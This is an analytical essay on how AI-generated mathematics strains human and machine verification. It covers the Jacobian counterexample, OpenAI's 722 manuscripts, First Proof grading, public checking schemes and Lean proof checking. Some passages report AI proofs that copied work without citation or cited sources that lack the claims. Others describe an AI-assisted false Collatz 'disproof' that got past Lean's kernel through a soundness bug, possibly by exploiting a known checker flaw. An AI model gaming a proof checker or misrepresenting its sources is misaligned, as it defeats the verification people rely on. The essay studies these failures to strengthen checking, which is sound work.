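Jones saw that a team isn't enough if its members all know the same things. The National Institutes of Health, which funds medical research in the United States, had 178 standing panels, but each covered a narrow area and could not easily judge proposals that crossed the boundaries. Choosing the right experts is also hard when the first person to read a proposal doesn't know what expertise it needs. Jones thought this would create a demand for generalists, with shallower knowledge and wider networks. Inviting the public to help would also be a way to find expertise, but applicants would then have to disclose ideas that others might steal.

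Agrawal and colleagues point out that Jones's proposal makes sense only if teams have grown because knowledge has accumulated. If researchers work together to share expensive equipment, one evaluator may still be enough, since nobody needs the equipment to judge a grant application.

*Improving Scientific Judgments in Law and Government* describes a three-year randomised experiment that tested a related idea. In it, 336 prominent scientists agreed to advise on American patent applications. Their advice led examiners to search harder, cite more scientific literature and grant fewer applications at the first attempt. But the effects were much weaker, and the costs much higher, than earlier research had suggested. These were outside scientists advising a single examiner, whereas Jones had in mind teams of examiners within the patent office. Even so, the experiment is a reason to doubt that pooling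 expertise is cheap.

### Finding an answer and checking it

Computer scientists have a precise way to ask whether finding a solution is harder than checking one. Their standard example is 3-SAT, a puzzle made up of conditions such as "A is true, or B is false, or C is true". The task is to determine whether some choice of true or false for each variable meets every condition. With 100 variables there are 2¹⁰⁰ choices, or about 10³⁰, far too many to try one by one. But a computer can confirm a choice that works by going through the list once, so that choice serves as a certificate, like the factors of 8051.

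3-SAT belongs to a class of problems called NP. A yes-or-no problem is in NP if every "yes" has a certificate that a computer can check in polynomial time, which means that the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. The class P contains the problems that a computer can solve in polynomial time without a certificate. Every problem in P is also in NP, but nobody has proved whether the two classes are the same. Most computer scientists believe they differ, which would mean that some answers are much harder to find than to check.

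In October 2026 an OpenAI model refuted a stronger belief, the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which held that the time needed to solve 3-SAT must grow exponentially with the number of variables, n. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2026) reported that the model found a method whose running time grows roughly like exp(n/√log n). Because √log n keeps rising, this method is eventually faster than any method whose exponent is a fixed fraction of n. But √log n rises extremely slowly. At a million variables it is only about 3.7, so the exponent is still around 270,000 and the running time is far from polynomial.

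The refutation therefore leaves P versus NP open, but it weakens many arguments that other problems are hard, because those arguments assume the hypothesis. It also makes the gap between finding and checking smaller for 3-SAT than most experts had thought. Checking was always quick, and the refutation doesn't change that. Even a practical proof that P equals NP would mainly help computers find certificates, and wouldn't help with results that don't have one.

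### The Jacobian counterexample

The Jacobian conjecture had been open since 1939. It concerned maps that use polynomials to turn one list of numbers into another of the same length. At each point, a quantity called the Jacobian determinant measures how much the map stretches or shrinks the space nearby. If the determinant isn't zero, the map is reversible near that point. According to the conjecture, a map whose determinant is the same non-zero number everywhere must be reversible as a whole.

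On 20 July 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a counterexample that the company's model Claude Fable 5 had helped to find. The announcement was a casual post on X, as Monash Lens' *‘hello there the jacobian conjecture is false thanx’* described. The map turns (x, y, z) into these three numbers:

- (1 + xy)³z + y²(1 + xy)(4 + 3xy)
- y + 3x(1 + xy)²z + 3xy²(4 + 3xy)
- 2x − 3x²y − x³z

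A brief calculation confirms that the determinant is −2 everywhere. But the map sends (0, 0, −1/4), (1, −3/2, 13/2) and (−1, 3/2, 13/2) all to the same point, (−1/4, 0, 0), so it can't be reversible. Anyone can check this by substitution. At (1, −3/2, 13/2), for instance, the last formula gives 2 + 9/2 − 13/2 = 0, which matches the last coordinate of (−1/4, 0, 0).

Nobody was likely to find this map by trial and error. In *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026), a post on the blog What's new, Terence Tao explained that 1,299 coefficients of the determinant all had to vanish, but a polynomial of this kind has only 120 coefficients to adjust. Arno van den Essen, who had worked on the conjecture since 1985, received the counterexample by email within hours. In *An elementary way to find a counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture* (2026), he wrote that it was not at all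 clear how Alpöge had found it, and he set out a route that needs no AI.

Checking the counterexample took less than a day. Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz (2026), in *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture*, confirmed the map with the proof assistant Isabelle on the day of the announcement, and other people posted checks in Lean. *A five-variable counterexample to the Hessian conjecture* (2026) points out that a reader can also do the whole check by hand.

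Here the premise that checking takes nearly as much expertise as producing is false. Specialists in algebraic geometry had failed to settle the question for 87 years, but a student who knows some calculus can confirm the answer. The conjecture remains open in two dimensions. If it is true there, the proof will have to cover every possible map, so checking a few points won't be enough.

### Why most research has no certificate

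A counterexample is easy to check because the reader only has to check one case. A general theorem covers infinitely many cases, so readers need a proof. Proofs written for people leave out steps that only readers trained in the field can be expected to fill in. Claims that something does not exist can be harder still to check. For example, when a 3-SAT puzzle has no solution, no known method guarantees a short proof of that fact.

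Outside mathematics, the evidence for a claim often lies outside the paper, as with a drug trial. Other claims, such as Jones's explanation for the growth of research teams, depend on weighing rival causes, which a reader can't do with a quick calculation.

Even without a certificate, checking a result is usually easier than producing it. People can follow many proofs that they could never have found. But checking a proof requires much of the same background knowledge as finding it, and without that knowledge checking becomes slow or impossible. Celik and Al-Hashimi observe that a claim an expert can assess in minutes may take a novice days and may be beyond a researcher from another field. They add that the length of an AI system's answer is a poor guide to how much work it takes to check, because a short answer can contain an assumption that takes days to investigate.

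So the premise is roughly right about knowledge when results lack certificates, but wrong about time and ingenuity. The argument still applies to much of research, but its conclusion should be narrower, because AI could produce a million results like the Jacobian counterexample without overwhelming anyone's ability to confirm them.

The harm also depends on what people do with unchecked results. Celik and Al-Hashimi use the term "verification debt" for checking that is still outstanding when researchers rely on a claim. In their account, an unchecked idea creates no debt as long as everyone can see that it is provisional and nobody treats it as evidence. The debt begins when researchers use the idea to support an experiment or another claim, and it becomes harder to clear as more work depends on it. Some researchers make such reliance visible. For example, a 1 November post on Computational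 Complexity about the consequences of the recent OpenAI and Anthropic results was explicitly based on the assumption that their proofs were correct.

### A model of the cost of checking

Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, apply a similar argument to the whole economy. (AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, AI that can match people at most kinds of work.) In the simple version of their model, every task has a number i between 0 and 1, with higher numbers for tasks that are harder to automate. The cost of having an AI agent do a task is

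c_A = i ÷ K

where K combines computing power with the knowledge available to AI systems. The cost of having a person check the outcome is

c_H = w × t ÷ S

where w is the expert's wage and S is the expert's experience. The term t is the time it takes for the truth about the outcome to emerge. This might be milliseconds for an error in a computer program and years for an investment in a new company.

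A firm automates a task if c_A is below the wage, and can afford to check it if c_H is below a budget, B. If the wage is 100, t is 2 and S is 4, checking costs 50, which a firm with a budget of 60 can afford. If experience (S) falls to 3, the cost rises to about 67 and the firm can no longer afford the check. Doubling K halves the cost of automating every task but doesn't change the cost of checking.

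The two thresholds divide work into four regimes. The names are those of Catalini and colleagues, while the research examples are only illustrations.

| Regime | Cheap to automate? | Affordable to check? | Possible example from research |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe Industrial Zone | Yes | Yes | Finding a counterexample |
| Runaway Risk Zone | Yes | No | Predicting a drug's effects in 20 years |
| Human Artisan Zone | No | Yes | Building a delicate instrument that either works or doesn't |
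| Pure Tacit Zone | No | No | Choosing which new field to support for a generation |

Catalini and colleagues define the "measurability gap" as the share of tasks that agents can do cheaply minus the share that people can afford to check. If these shares are 80% and 50%, the gap is 30 points. They acknowledge that the tasks that matter are those in the Runaway Risk Zone, which agents can do cheaply but people can't afford to check. The gap can understate the size of this zone because some of the tasks that people can afford to check may be ones that agents can't do. If those tasks make up 10 of the 50 points, the zone contains 40% of all tasks.

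As K grows without limit, agents become able to do almost everything, while the share people can check stays below some ceiling. That share may even fall if, as Catalini and colleagues predict, automation removes the junior work through which experts gain experience. They also expect firms to use unchecked agents anyway, because the firms keep the gains while others bear much of the risk.

### Whether biology limits the cost of checking

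Catalini and colleagues call the cost of checking "biologically bottlenecked" because it depends on human time and experience. Human time is limited, and a person who can judge one agent's work can't give the same attention to a hundred at once. But limited time doesn't limit how many results a person can check in an hour, and biology doesn't fix any of the terms in the formula for c_H. A certificate can reduce t from decades to minutes, as the Jacobian counterexample did.

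The paper gives ways to lower the cost of checking or make it affordable. Better monitoring tools would reduce t, practice on simulated cases would increase S, and making firms liable for mistakes would increase B. Catalini and colleagues also accept that some results, such as protein structures and mathematical proofs, are easy to check. They contrast these with thalidomide, a drug that chemists made before biologists could check its long-term effects. Their formal result that checking lags behind automation assumes that institutions don't change. The model therefore shows what happens if computing power grows and tools, training and law don't keep up, but it isn't evidence that this will happen.

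Catalini and colleagues' definitions also create a difficulty. When a check becomes mechanical, such as running a standard software test, they reclassify it from human checking to work that machines can do. What remains therefore needs human judgement by definition. The model does not estimate how much remains, which is the important question.

Even the effect of experience is uncertain. If wages stay the same, doubling an expert's experience, S, halves the cost of checking. But Catalini and colleagues suggest that wages may rise faster than experience, in proportion to S^ζ with ζ above 1. If ζ is 1.5, doubling S raises the cost by 41%. The result depends on how scarce the best experts are and what else they could be doing, which are questions of economics more than biology.

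The formula also makes checking ten times as expensive if the truth takes ten times as long to emerge, even if the expert spends only an afternoon reading. Catalini and colleagues justify this by treating the expert as responsible for the outcome until it is known. That describes an insurer well but a journal referee poorly, since a referee reads a paper for a few days or weeks and seldom pays anything if it turns out to be wrong.

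Catalini and colleagues' account of how experts will divide their time is more persuasive. Since experts can't examine everything, they will check samples, and firms will hire them mainly where mistakes are expensive, as in healthcare, finance and defence. Researchers rarely have to compensate anyone for a false theorem or mistaken finding in basic science. If their account is right, the market will provide little expert checking of such work, and most of that checking will depend on people willing to do it for other reasons.

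## Refereeing and its delays

Most people who check research for reasons other than money are referees. When a journal asks for their advice on a paper, they judge whether the work is new and interesting as well as whether it is right. Referees of experimental papers rely on the paper's description of the experiment and hardly ever repeat it.

Referees also miss many errors. In *What Errors Do Peer Reviewers Detect, and Does Training Improve Their Ability to Detect Them?* (2008), Schroter and colleagues put nine major errors into medical papers and sent the papers to reviewers for the BMJ, who found about three on average. The number theorist Melvyn Nathanson complained in *Desperately Seeking Mathematical Truth* (2008) that many mathematical referees read the introduction and the theorems, glance at the proofs, and recommend publication if nothing looks wrong. That is one mathematician's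 impression, but if it is even partly right, a published theorem may have been checked much less than its readers suppose.

### How long refereeing takes

Björk and Solomon (2013) found in *The Publishing Delay in Scholarly Peer-Reviewed Journals* that the average time from submission to publication was about nine months in chemistry, 13 in mathematics and 18 in business and economics. These figures include the wait between acceptance and publication, so they overstate the time spent on refereeing. They also cover only one period, so they don't show whether the delay in mathematics has grown.

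In *The Slowdown of the Economics Publishing Process* (2002), Glenn Ellison found that the leading economics journals took six to nine months to accept a paper around 1970 and 20 to 30 months by the end of the 1990s. Much of the extra time came from journals asking authors for more extensive revisions, which Ellison attributed to changing norms. The burden of knowledge could also slow refereeing, since narrower experts should find papers harder to judge, but Ellison found little evidence that papers took longer to review because they had become more complex.

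Nature's *Does It Take Too Long to Publish Research?* (Powell, 2016) describes an analysis in which the median time from submission to acceptance in biomedicine stayed at around 100 days for more than 30 years. At Nature, though, the median rose from 85 days to just over 150 in a decade. Refereeing times therefore depend heavily on what journals ask of authors and are poor evidence of how hard papers are to check.

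### The referees who ran out of energy

Sometimes the checking is too hard. In 1611 Johannes Kepler conjectured that no arrangement of equal spheres fills space more densely than the pyramid in which greengrocers stack oranges. Thomas Hales announced a proof in 1998, completed with help from a student, Samuel Ferguson. It consisted of about 250 pages of text and three gigabytes of computer programs and data.

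Annals of Mathematics gave the proof to a panel of 12 referees, many more than usual, who worked on it for about four years. In 2003 the panel's head, Gábor Fejes Tóth, reported that they were 99% certain the proof was correct but could not certify all the computer calculations. Robert MacPherson, an editor of the journal, told Hales that the referees never would, because "they have run out of energy to devote to the problem".

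The panel had found no serious error, and its members had the right expertise, but they could not check everything. More time would probably not have helped, because they were already exhausted. In 2005 the journal published the part of the proof written for human readers. By then Hales had started the Flyspeck project to rewrite the whole argument so that proof assistants could check it. Doubts about the proof lasted until the team finished in 2014, when software had checked what the referees could not. The team published its account in 2017, 19 years after the original announcement.

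### More papers for the same referees

Unlike Hales's referees, who had one enormous proof to check, referees now face a great many papers of ordinary length. According to Zong and Zhang (2026), in *AI-Native Academia Should Build a Community Verification Layer*, submissions to the main track of NeurIPS, a large machine learning conference, rose from 9,467 in 2020 to 21,575 in 2025. The conference used more than 20,000 reviewers, but if each paper needs four reviews, each reviewer must still write more than four on average.

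Submissions have risen more sharply in theoretical computer science. STOC, one of the field's leading conferences, received about 800 submissions for each of the two editions before 2027. In November 2026, the public list for the 2027 edition showed 1,665. In *STOC 2027: Explaining the New Policies* (2026), the programme committee wrote that AI had made it much easier to produce papers on important problems without understanding them. The committee limited each author to five submissions, made the submissions public under their authors' names, and required a video in which an author explains the work.

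Suppose a conference has 800 papers, assigns three referees to each, and has 24,000 hours of refereeing time in total. Each review gets 10 hours. With 1,665 papers and the same total time, each review gets 4.8 hours. The time spent checking falls by a larger proportion, because a referee must first learn a paper's definitions and background. If that takes three hours, the time left for checking falls from seven hours to 1.8, a cut of about three-quarters.

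A conference has a fixed date, but a journal can keep to 10 hours per review and let the queue grow. If the journal has enough referees for 800 papers a year and receives 1,665, 865 will be left over after one year. A paper that arrives then will wait about 13 months before anyone starts reading it, and one that arrives a year later will wait about 26. The hours are invented, but any system with a fixed number of referees has to choose between hasty reviews, long waits and leaving some papers unread.

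STOC's rules instead address the problem by making it harder to submit papers. The limit of five stops a few people from flooding the conference, although 333 authors working alone could still have filled the November list. The video requirement is cleverer, because authors who don't understand their own proof will find it hard to explain, even if an AI system can write the script. But a good explanation doesn't show that the proof is correct, so somebody still has to read the proof.

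### 722 manuscripts in one day

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI posted its results as 722 manuscripts on the code-sharing site GitHub, without submitting them to a journal or conference. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) counts 372 problems, while Torres counts 377 results.

The company published answers to 372 of the roughly 4,000 problems it had given its model. According to *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026), it classed 63% of these as fully solved and another 27% as solved in special cases. Each result took an average of three hours of computing. Only 78 were counterexamples, which are often quick to confirm. Most of the others were general proofs, and some were very long. One 199-page paper, which proved a weaker form of the Riemann hypothesis, took much more computing than average. Another paper, of 62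 pages, showed that no algorithm can decide for every polynomial equation whether it has a solution in fractions. It relied on two other new results from the same release, so checking it required checking those as well.

Within a day, OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts. One contained a sign error that invalidated its argument, and the other two depended on it. By 10 October the company had repaired 14 more, which Leech and colleagues consider normal for research at the frontier of mathematics. The three withdrawals, out of 722 manuscripts, count only the papers in which somebody had found a fatal error by then. None of the three had Lean code. OpenAI had formalised the main results of about 300 manuscripts, according to Signal Desk's *‘Pure insanity’* (2026), although Kevin Buzzard later pointed out in Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) that some of the code leaves out the paper's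 main theorem. More than 400 manuscripts had not been formalised, so readers had to check them.

*100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (Proofs and Prompts, 2026) collected short responses from mathematicians in the days after the release, and many were amazed. Tim Santens had thought of one of the results as "complete science fiction". Roman Sauer was stunned to find a favourite trick, which replaces one kind of geometric object with another, in the solutions to two problems that had nothing else in common. Sauer could recognise the idea at once after years of using it, but few other readers could have.

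Others objected to how OpenAI had released the work. Benjamin Friedman, in *Human skepticism and formal verification* (Proofs and Prompts, 2026), complained that people were calling the problems solved on the day the papers appeared, before mathematicians could verify them. The company had also listed itself as the author of every paper. In ordinary publishing, a named author answers readers' questions and loses some reputation if the proof fails. OpenAI also has a reputation to lose, but readers with questions about a proof have no obvious person to ask.

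### Results with a panel of their own

OpenAI had handled an earlier result, its May 2026 disproof of Erdős's unit distance conjecture, more cautiously. The conjecture concerns how many pairs of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. Nine outside mathematicians verified the argument, and the company published experts' comments with the announcement. One of the nine was Thomas Bloom, who maintains the main list of Erdős's problems. In October 2025, OpenAI had claimed that a model had solved ten of Erdős's open problems, and Bloom pointed out within days that the model had only found solutions that were already published, as Mentat's *The redemption proof* recounts.

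A panel of five outside experts examined OpenAI's October proof that quantum Yang–Mills theory, which describes the carriers of the strong nuclear force, is mathematically well defined in four dimensions. They accepted it in November, within weeks of its release. A computer had already checked the proof, but the panel added in its report, *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory* (Douglas, Gross and colleagues, 2026), that OpenAI had not properly credited the earlier human work the proof relies on. A proof assistant would not have detected this, or that somebody had already solved an Erdős problem.

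These panels worked well, but each examined a single famous result. Panels of five for all 372 problems would have 1,860 places to fill, and panels of nine would have 3,348. The experts would also need to know the relevant field. There may be only a handful of specialists in an obscure corner of algebra, and some of the problems in the release probably interest nobody else.

### Three rounds of First Proof

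An experiment called First Proof gives the best evidence of how much labour checking takes. Its organisers, a group of research mathematicians, ask AI systems to solve problems that people have solved but whose proofs they have not published. In the first round, in February 2026, anyone could take part, and OpenAI and Google each posted attempts at all ten problems. Together they seem to have solved up to eight, at least partially. In *As AI keeps improving, mathematicians struggle to foretell their own future* (Howlett, 2026), Daniel Litt of the University of Toronto said that AI systems had also produced "thousands and thousands of pages of garbage". Experts disagreed about whether one of Google's proofs was valid. Even OpenAI acknowledged, in *Our First Proof submissions* (2026), that correctness is hard to establish without expert review.

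The organisers therefore hired referees for the second round. In June, 30 experts met at Harvard for two days to grade 39 solutions from four AI systems (Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026, *First Proof Second Batch*). Two or three referees graded each solution without knowing which system had written it. They could call it essentially flawless, ask for minor or major revisions, or reject it. A gap called for only minor revisions if a competent mathematician could fix it without anyone needing to review the correction. Seven of the ten problems received at least one passing solution.

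Thirty people working for two days is 60 person-days, or about a day and a half for each solution. The solutions were at most 12 pages long, and the people who set the problems had suggested the referees, which made it easier than usual to find the right experts. At the same rate, OpenAI's 722 manuscripts would take about 1,100 person-days, or five years of one person's work, assuming all of them are short. If the time grows with the number of pages, the 199-page paper alone would take 25 days.

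The referees' reports help explain why the work is slow. Human authors usually spend most words on the hardest part of a proof, whereas the AI solutions often covered routine steps meticulously and difficult ones hastily. In some, the only support for a crucial claim was an appeal to "standard arguments" or a citation to papers that did not contain it. One solution to a problem in probability relied on two such claims. The referees constructed a counterexample to one, and the other did not seem to appear in the sources either. Referees often skim the routine parts of a paper and trust its citations, but neither habit is safe with these solutions.

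Correct proofs can also be hard to check. Three systems solved a geometry problem by adapting a published proof by Richard Schwartz, and one copied parts of it line by line without citation. None drew the diagrams that people in the field need to follow such a construction. Mohammed Abouzaid of Stanford, one of the organisers, told Harvard FAS that a main finding was "how hard it is to check these solutions".

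By the third round, in October, AI systems had become much better and cheaper, but grading each solution took almost as much labour as before. OpenAI's system solved seven of ten problems for $36 in total, compared with five for $117 in June, according to First Proof (2026). The best system solved nine for $1,888. Thirty experts again met for two days, this time to grade at most 45 solutions. AI systems may come to do much of this grading, but people first have to check how well they grade. *QEDBench* (2026), which compares AI judges with human ones on university-level proofs, used more than 1,000 hours of human evaluation.

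The third round also tried a simple way to save referees' time. Correctness scores ran from −1 to 1, so a wrong answer could lower a system's total, while declining to answer scored zero. *Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery* (2026) reports that Anthropic's system, Siege, declined five of the ten problems and got only three right. Referees therefore had five fewer solutions to check, which the system had presumably rated as weak. People who post doubtful AI proofs online face no comparable penalty.

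### Whether the delay is useful

Ofer Azar defended slow refereeing in *The Slowdown in First-Response Times of Economics Journals* (2007), arguing that slow replies save referees work by discouraging authors from sending weak papers to top journals on the off chance of acceptance. Time also lets other people use a result and find its faults. In 1979 Richard DeMillo, Richard Lipton and Alan Perlis argued that mathematicians come to believe a theorem only through this social process.

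Refereeing exposed a serious gap in Andrew Wiles's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. Wiles announced the proof in June 1993, and that summer Nick Katz, one of the referees, went through part of it line by line. Katz's questions revealed the gap, which took Wiles and Richard Taylor until September 1994 to repair. Without this refereeing, a journal might have published the flawed proof.

But the example supports careful reading, and for most of its time at a journal a paper isn't being read. A referee may keep a paper for two months and spend a day on it. *What Policies Increase Prosocial Behavior?* (Chetty, Saez and Sándor, 2014) reports an experiment with 1,500 referees at the Journal of Public Economics. Referees given four weeks instead of six returned their reports about twelve days sooner, with no sign that the reports were worse. So some of the delay, at least at that journal, came from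 papers waiting for referees to start on them.

Azar's argument also weakens when papers become cheap to produce. A long wait matters to an economist who has spent two years on a paper and needs a job. It matters much less to somebody who can produce another paper for a few dollars while waiting, and not at all to a company that posts its work without submitting it to a journal. The queue then holds up careful authors as much as careless ones. Terence Tao has warned that mathematicians may go from a scarcity of proofs to an overload (The Decoder, *AI keeps cracking unsolved math problems and mathematicians have mixed feelings*). If so, there is a strong case for protecting referees' reading time, but not for making authors wait. Limits on submissions and penalties for wrong answers would deter weak work more directly.

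### Checking in public

If journals can't supply enough referees, one alternative is to let anyone check any proof. Marco Trombetti of the University of Naples founded a website for this. *ProofForum* (Trombetti, 2026) describes it as a public collection of AI-generated proofs where readers can point out gaps, repair arguments, note that a result is already known, or certify that a proof seems correct. The site would record each contribution so that checkers get credit. It would also show which problems AI systems have already attempted, which could keep several groups from paying for the same computation.

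Trombetti has posted AI-generated solutions to problems in group theory on the site without checking every detail, and hopes that somebody who cares about the problems will finish the checking. This is honest, since readers know the solutions haven't been fully checked. It also shows the weakness of the plan, because the site makes it easier to hand work to other people but obliges nobody to accept it.

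Zong and Zhang's "Community Verification Layer" is more elaborate. They observe that researchers already do a good deal of checking when they teach a paper, rerun its code or build on its theorem, but that most of these checks are never shared. Their system would attach each check to a particular claim in a particular version of a paper and record how deep it went, on an eight-level scale from a note on the paper's relevance to successful use of the result in later work. A hundred people calling a proof plausible would then not outweigh one person who had audited it. Contributors would give their judgement before seeing anyone else's, which should help keep one person's mistake from spreading.

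The system would also suggest what to check next. Its priority score multiplies six things: the checker's competence for the task, how uncertain the claim is, how much depends on it, how neglected it is, how independent the checker is, and how much this kind of check would add. It then divides by the expected effort, measured here in hours. A neglected lemma that scores 0.8 on all six and takes 10 hours to check would have a priority of 0.8⁶ ÷ 10, or about 0.026. A famous theorem with the same scores, except 0.2 for uncertainty and neglect, would get about 0.008 if it took two hours, so the lemma would come first even though it takes five times as long to check.

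This is a sensible way to allocate scarce attention, but it doesn't increase the supply. Somebody also has to estimate the six numbers, and judging how uncertain a proof is may require reading much of it. Zong and Zhang leave the estimates to pilot projects. They accept that different sciences need different standards. They also accept that people could flood the system with worthless papers, so the right to be listed would not include a right to experts' time.

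The larger doubt is whether people would take part. In 2006 Nature invited authors to post their papers for open comment alongside normal refereeing. Only 71 agreed, about 5% of those it asked, and 33 of their papers received no comments. Readers are more willing to take part when a paper is famous or AI can help them, as with the 940-page draft in which they found problems within hours. Public checking will therefore probably work best for results that would attract attention anyway. For obscure results, somebody needs to pick a suitable expert, ask for a report, and keep asking until it arrives, as a good editor does.

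## Formal verification: proofs checked by machine

Editors would need fewer experts if a computer could check proofs step by step. Software did this for the Kepler proof after Hales's referees had given up, but people first had to rewrite the proof as code. Hales (2026), in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*, estimates that this took about 20 work-years for 500,000 lines. AI systems can now do the rewriting, called autoformalisation. In August 2026 Anthropic's model Claude wrote a 13-million-line proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days. Line counts exaggerate the difference in speed because AI-written proofs tend to be longer than necessary. Hales mentions one, about packing spheres in 24 dimensions, that was later cut from about 500,000 lines to 200,000.

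### How Lean checks a proof

Leonardo de Moura created Lean in 2013 while working at Microsoft. In Lean, both the statement of a theorem and its proof are code. This short example proves that the sum of two even numbers is even:

```lean
theorem even_add_even (a b m n : Nat)
    (ha : a = 2 * m) (hb : b = 2 * n) :
    a + b = 2 * (m + n) := by
  rw [ha, hb]
  rw [Nat.mul_add]
```

1. Line 1 names the theorem and introduces four natural numbers.
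2. Line 2 assumes that a is twice m and b is twice n, which makes both of them even. It labels these assumptions ha and hb.
3. Line 3 makes the claim, that a + b is twice m + n and is therefore even too. The words after the claim tell Lean that a proof follows.
4. Line 4 uses the assumptions to replace a with 2m and b with 2n. What remains to prove is that 2m + 2n = 2(m + n).
5. Line 5 uses a theorem that Lean already has, Nat.mul_add, to multiply out the right-hand side. Both sides are now 2m + 2n, so the proof is complete.

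If line 3 claimed that a + b equals 2(m + n) + 1, Lean would accept it as a properly written statement but reject the proof, because the two sides would not be equal.

The command "rw", short for "rewrite", is a tactic, a small program that builds part of a proof. Lean combines the tactics' output into one long expression that spells out every step, and the kernel checks that expression. The kernel treats a statement as a type, much as "natural number" is a type, and a proof as an object of that type. Nat.mul_add works like a function that, given the numbers 2, m and n, returns a proof that 2(m + n) = 2m + 2n. Without any knowledge of even numbers, the kernel checks in a great many small steps that every function receives inputs of the expected types and that the final output has the type given in the statement.

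A faulty tactic does no harm as long as the kernel works, because the kernel will reject the faulty expression it produces. The same applies to an AI system that writes a proof by guesswork. Langley (2026) points out in *We have proof automation now* that once the statement is correct, all that matters in theory is that a proof exists. To trust a proof of any length, a reader therefore only has to trust the kernel and the statement, and the definitions and axioms that they rely on.

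A user could still cheat by adding the theorem itself as an axiom, or by writing "sorry", Lean's placeholder for a missing proof. Lean has a command that lists every axiom a proof depends on. Sonny's *What "Lean-Verified" Means, and What It Does Not* shows this command exposing both tricks in fake proofs that 2 + 2 = 5.

Most definitions come from Mathlib, a shared library that Mario Carneiro and Johannes Hölzl started in 2017. According to Hales, it now holds nearly 300,000 theorems and over 100,000 definitions from more than 700 contributors. The Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* (2026) presents Lean as a remedy for the "trust bottleneck" in mathematics, the reliance on other people's word that Hardwig described. A mathematician can rely on a stranger's theorem in Mathlib without proving it again, because the kernel has checked it, but someone still has to judge whether the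 definitions are right.

Formal proof can also reduce the number of experts needed to check a wide-ranging result, because they have to understand only the subject of the statement, not every field the proof draws on. The premise that checking a result takes nearly as much expertise as producing it is then false, even for a general theorem.

### The Riemann hypothesis in 17 million lines

The Riemann hypothesis concerns the zeta function, which takes complex numbers as input and is closely tied to how the prime numbers are spread out. According to the hypothesis, if zeta is zero at a number s, and s is not a negative even number, then the real part of s is 1/2. A mathematician can read Mathlib's version of this statement in a minute or two.

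On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge of Anthropic released a proof of the generalised Riemann hypothesis, which makes the same claim about a larger family of functions. This proof was far harder to read. According to Torres, Alpöge had worked on it with Claude for months. The number theorist Filippo Nuccio said that the argument drew on most of the number theory of the last 50 years. Written drafts ran to more than 250,000 pages. *AI is turning math into a science* (Cutts, 2026) recounts that Alpöge considered them "slop" that it would be wrong to dump on other mathematicians. Alpöge instead published a four-page note with 17 million lines of Lean.

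Cutts calculates that reading the code would take about 28,300 hours, assuming 100 characters a line, or 1.7 billion in total, and an average English reading speed of about 1,000 characters a minute. That is over 13 years of eight-hour working days, without any time to think about what the code means. Twenty referees could split the reading and finish in under a year, but none of them would have read the whole argument.

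Nobody attempted this. Eight days before the release, Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London had published four questions to ask about any proof that an AI system has written in Lean. The Lean and Mathlib communities set out to answer them.

The formal statement had to match the Riemann hypothesis as mathematicians understand it. It was already in Mathlib, where experts in Lean and number theory had vetted it, so this part did not depend on anything Claude had written. This is also why the communities' certificate names only the original hypothesis, not the generalised one.

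Buzzard also asked whether the code compiles, meaning Lean can process all of it without errors. Andrew Sutherland of MIT compiled it, followed by Simon DeDeo of Carnegie Mellon. By the next day dozens of people had compiled it and obtained the same file.

Code that compiles might still prove something other than the intended theorem. For example, it could redefine a term somewhere in its 17 million lines so that the theorem becomes trivially true. To rule this out, the communities put the theorem's statement in a separate file that used only Mathlib. Two programs then compared that statement with the theorem Alpöge's code proved, and both found an exact match.

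The remaining question was whether the proof exploited a bug in the kernel. The communities ran it through Lean's official kernel and several other checkers, written in different programming languages, and all of them accepted it. They ran the checkers on an exported file that contained the finished proof and no executable code, rather than on Alpöge's source code. *Can you hear the shape of a Lean soundness bug* explains that Lean code can carry out almost any instruction while it compiles. Malicious code in the source might therefore have interfered with the checking.

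The communities issued their certificate on 21 November, a day after the release. It settles whether the proof is correct, but mathematicians still have to work out why the argument succeeds.

### The false proof that two checkers accepted

That confidence depends on the checkers, and four months earlier one of them had failed. On 25 July Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture that Lean accepted although it was not a valid proof. The conjecture says that if you start with any positive whole number and repeatedly halve it when it is even, or triple it and add 1 when it is odd, you will always reach 1.

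In *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* (2026), Leonardo de Moura explained that the bug was in how Lean's kernel handled nested types, such as a tree whose branches are a list of smaller trees. The kernel builds a simpler auxiliary type for each nested type. If the original type had a parameter that its contents never used, that parameter disappeared from the auxiliary type and the kernel never checked it. A user could hide an invalid expression there and make the kernel accept a proof of "False", a statement that should have no proof. Since anything follows from a contradiction, the same trick could prove any theorem. Kiran Gopinathan reduced Kumar's code to a short proof of False and reported it on 28 July, and Lean's developers posted a fix an hour later.

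An independent checker should have caught the mistake. Chris Bailey wrote the main one, nanoda, in another language, Rust, and it examined the expression that the official kernel had skipped. But a week-old version had an unrelated bug that made it accept this particular expression. Kumar thinks this was a coincidence, but can't rule out that the AI model had seen a public report of the nanoda bug. A third checker, lean4lean, had the same mistake as the official kernel because its developer had copied that part of the design. Such correlated errors show that the number of checkers matters less than how differently people built them.

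Lawrence Paulson, who helped create the rival proof assistant Isabelle, drew a harsher lesson in *Why is it all in the kernel?* (2026). Lean stores complete proofs so that other programs can recheck them, which uses a lot of memory. Paulson knew of no case in which an independent checker had caught a false proof that a proof assistant's kernel had accepted, and compared the practice to towing a spare car that breaks down as well. Two days later de Moura reported that Daniel Selsam of OpenAI had used an AI system specialised in cybersecurity to search the official kernel for more mistakes. The system found several, and nanoda, an independent checker, caught all of them. The stored proof was also useful in November, when it let dozens of people test Alpöge's result without trusting one another's software.

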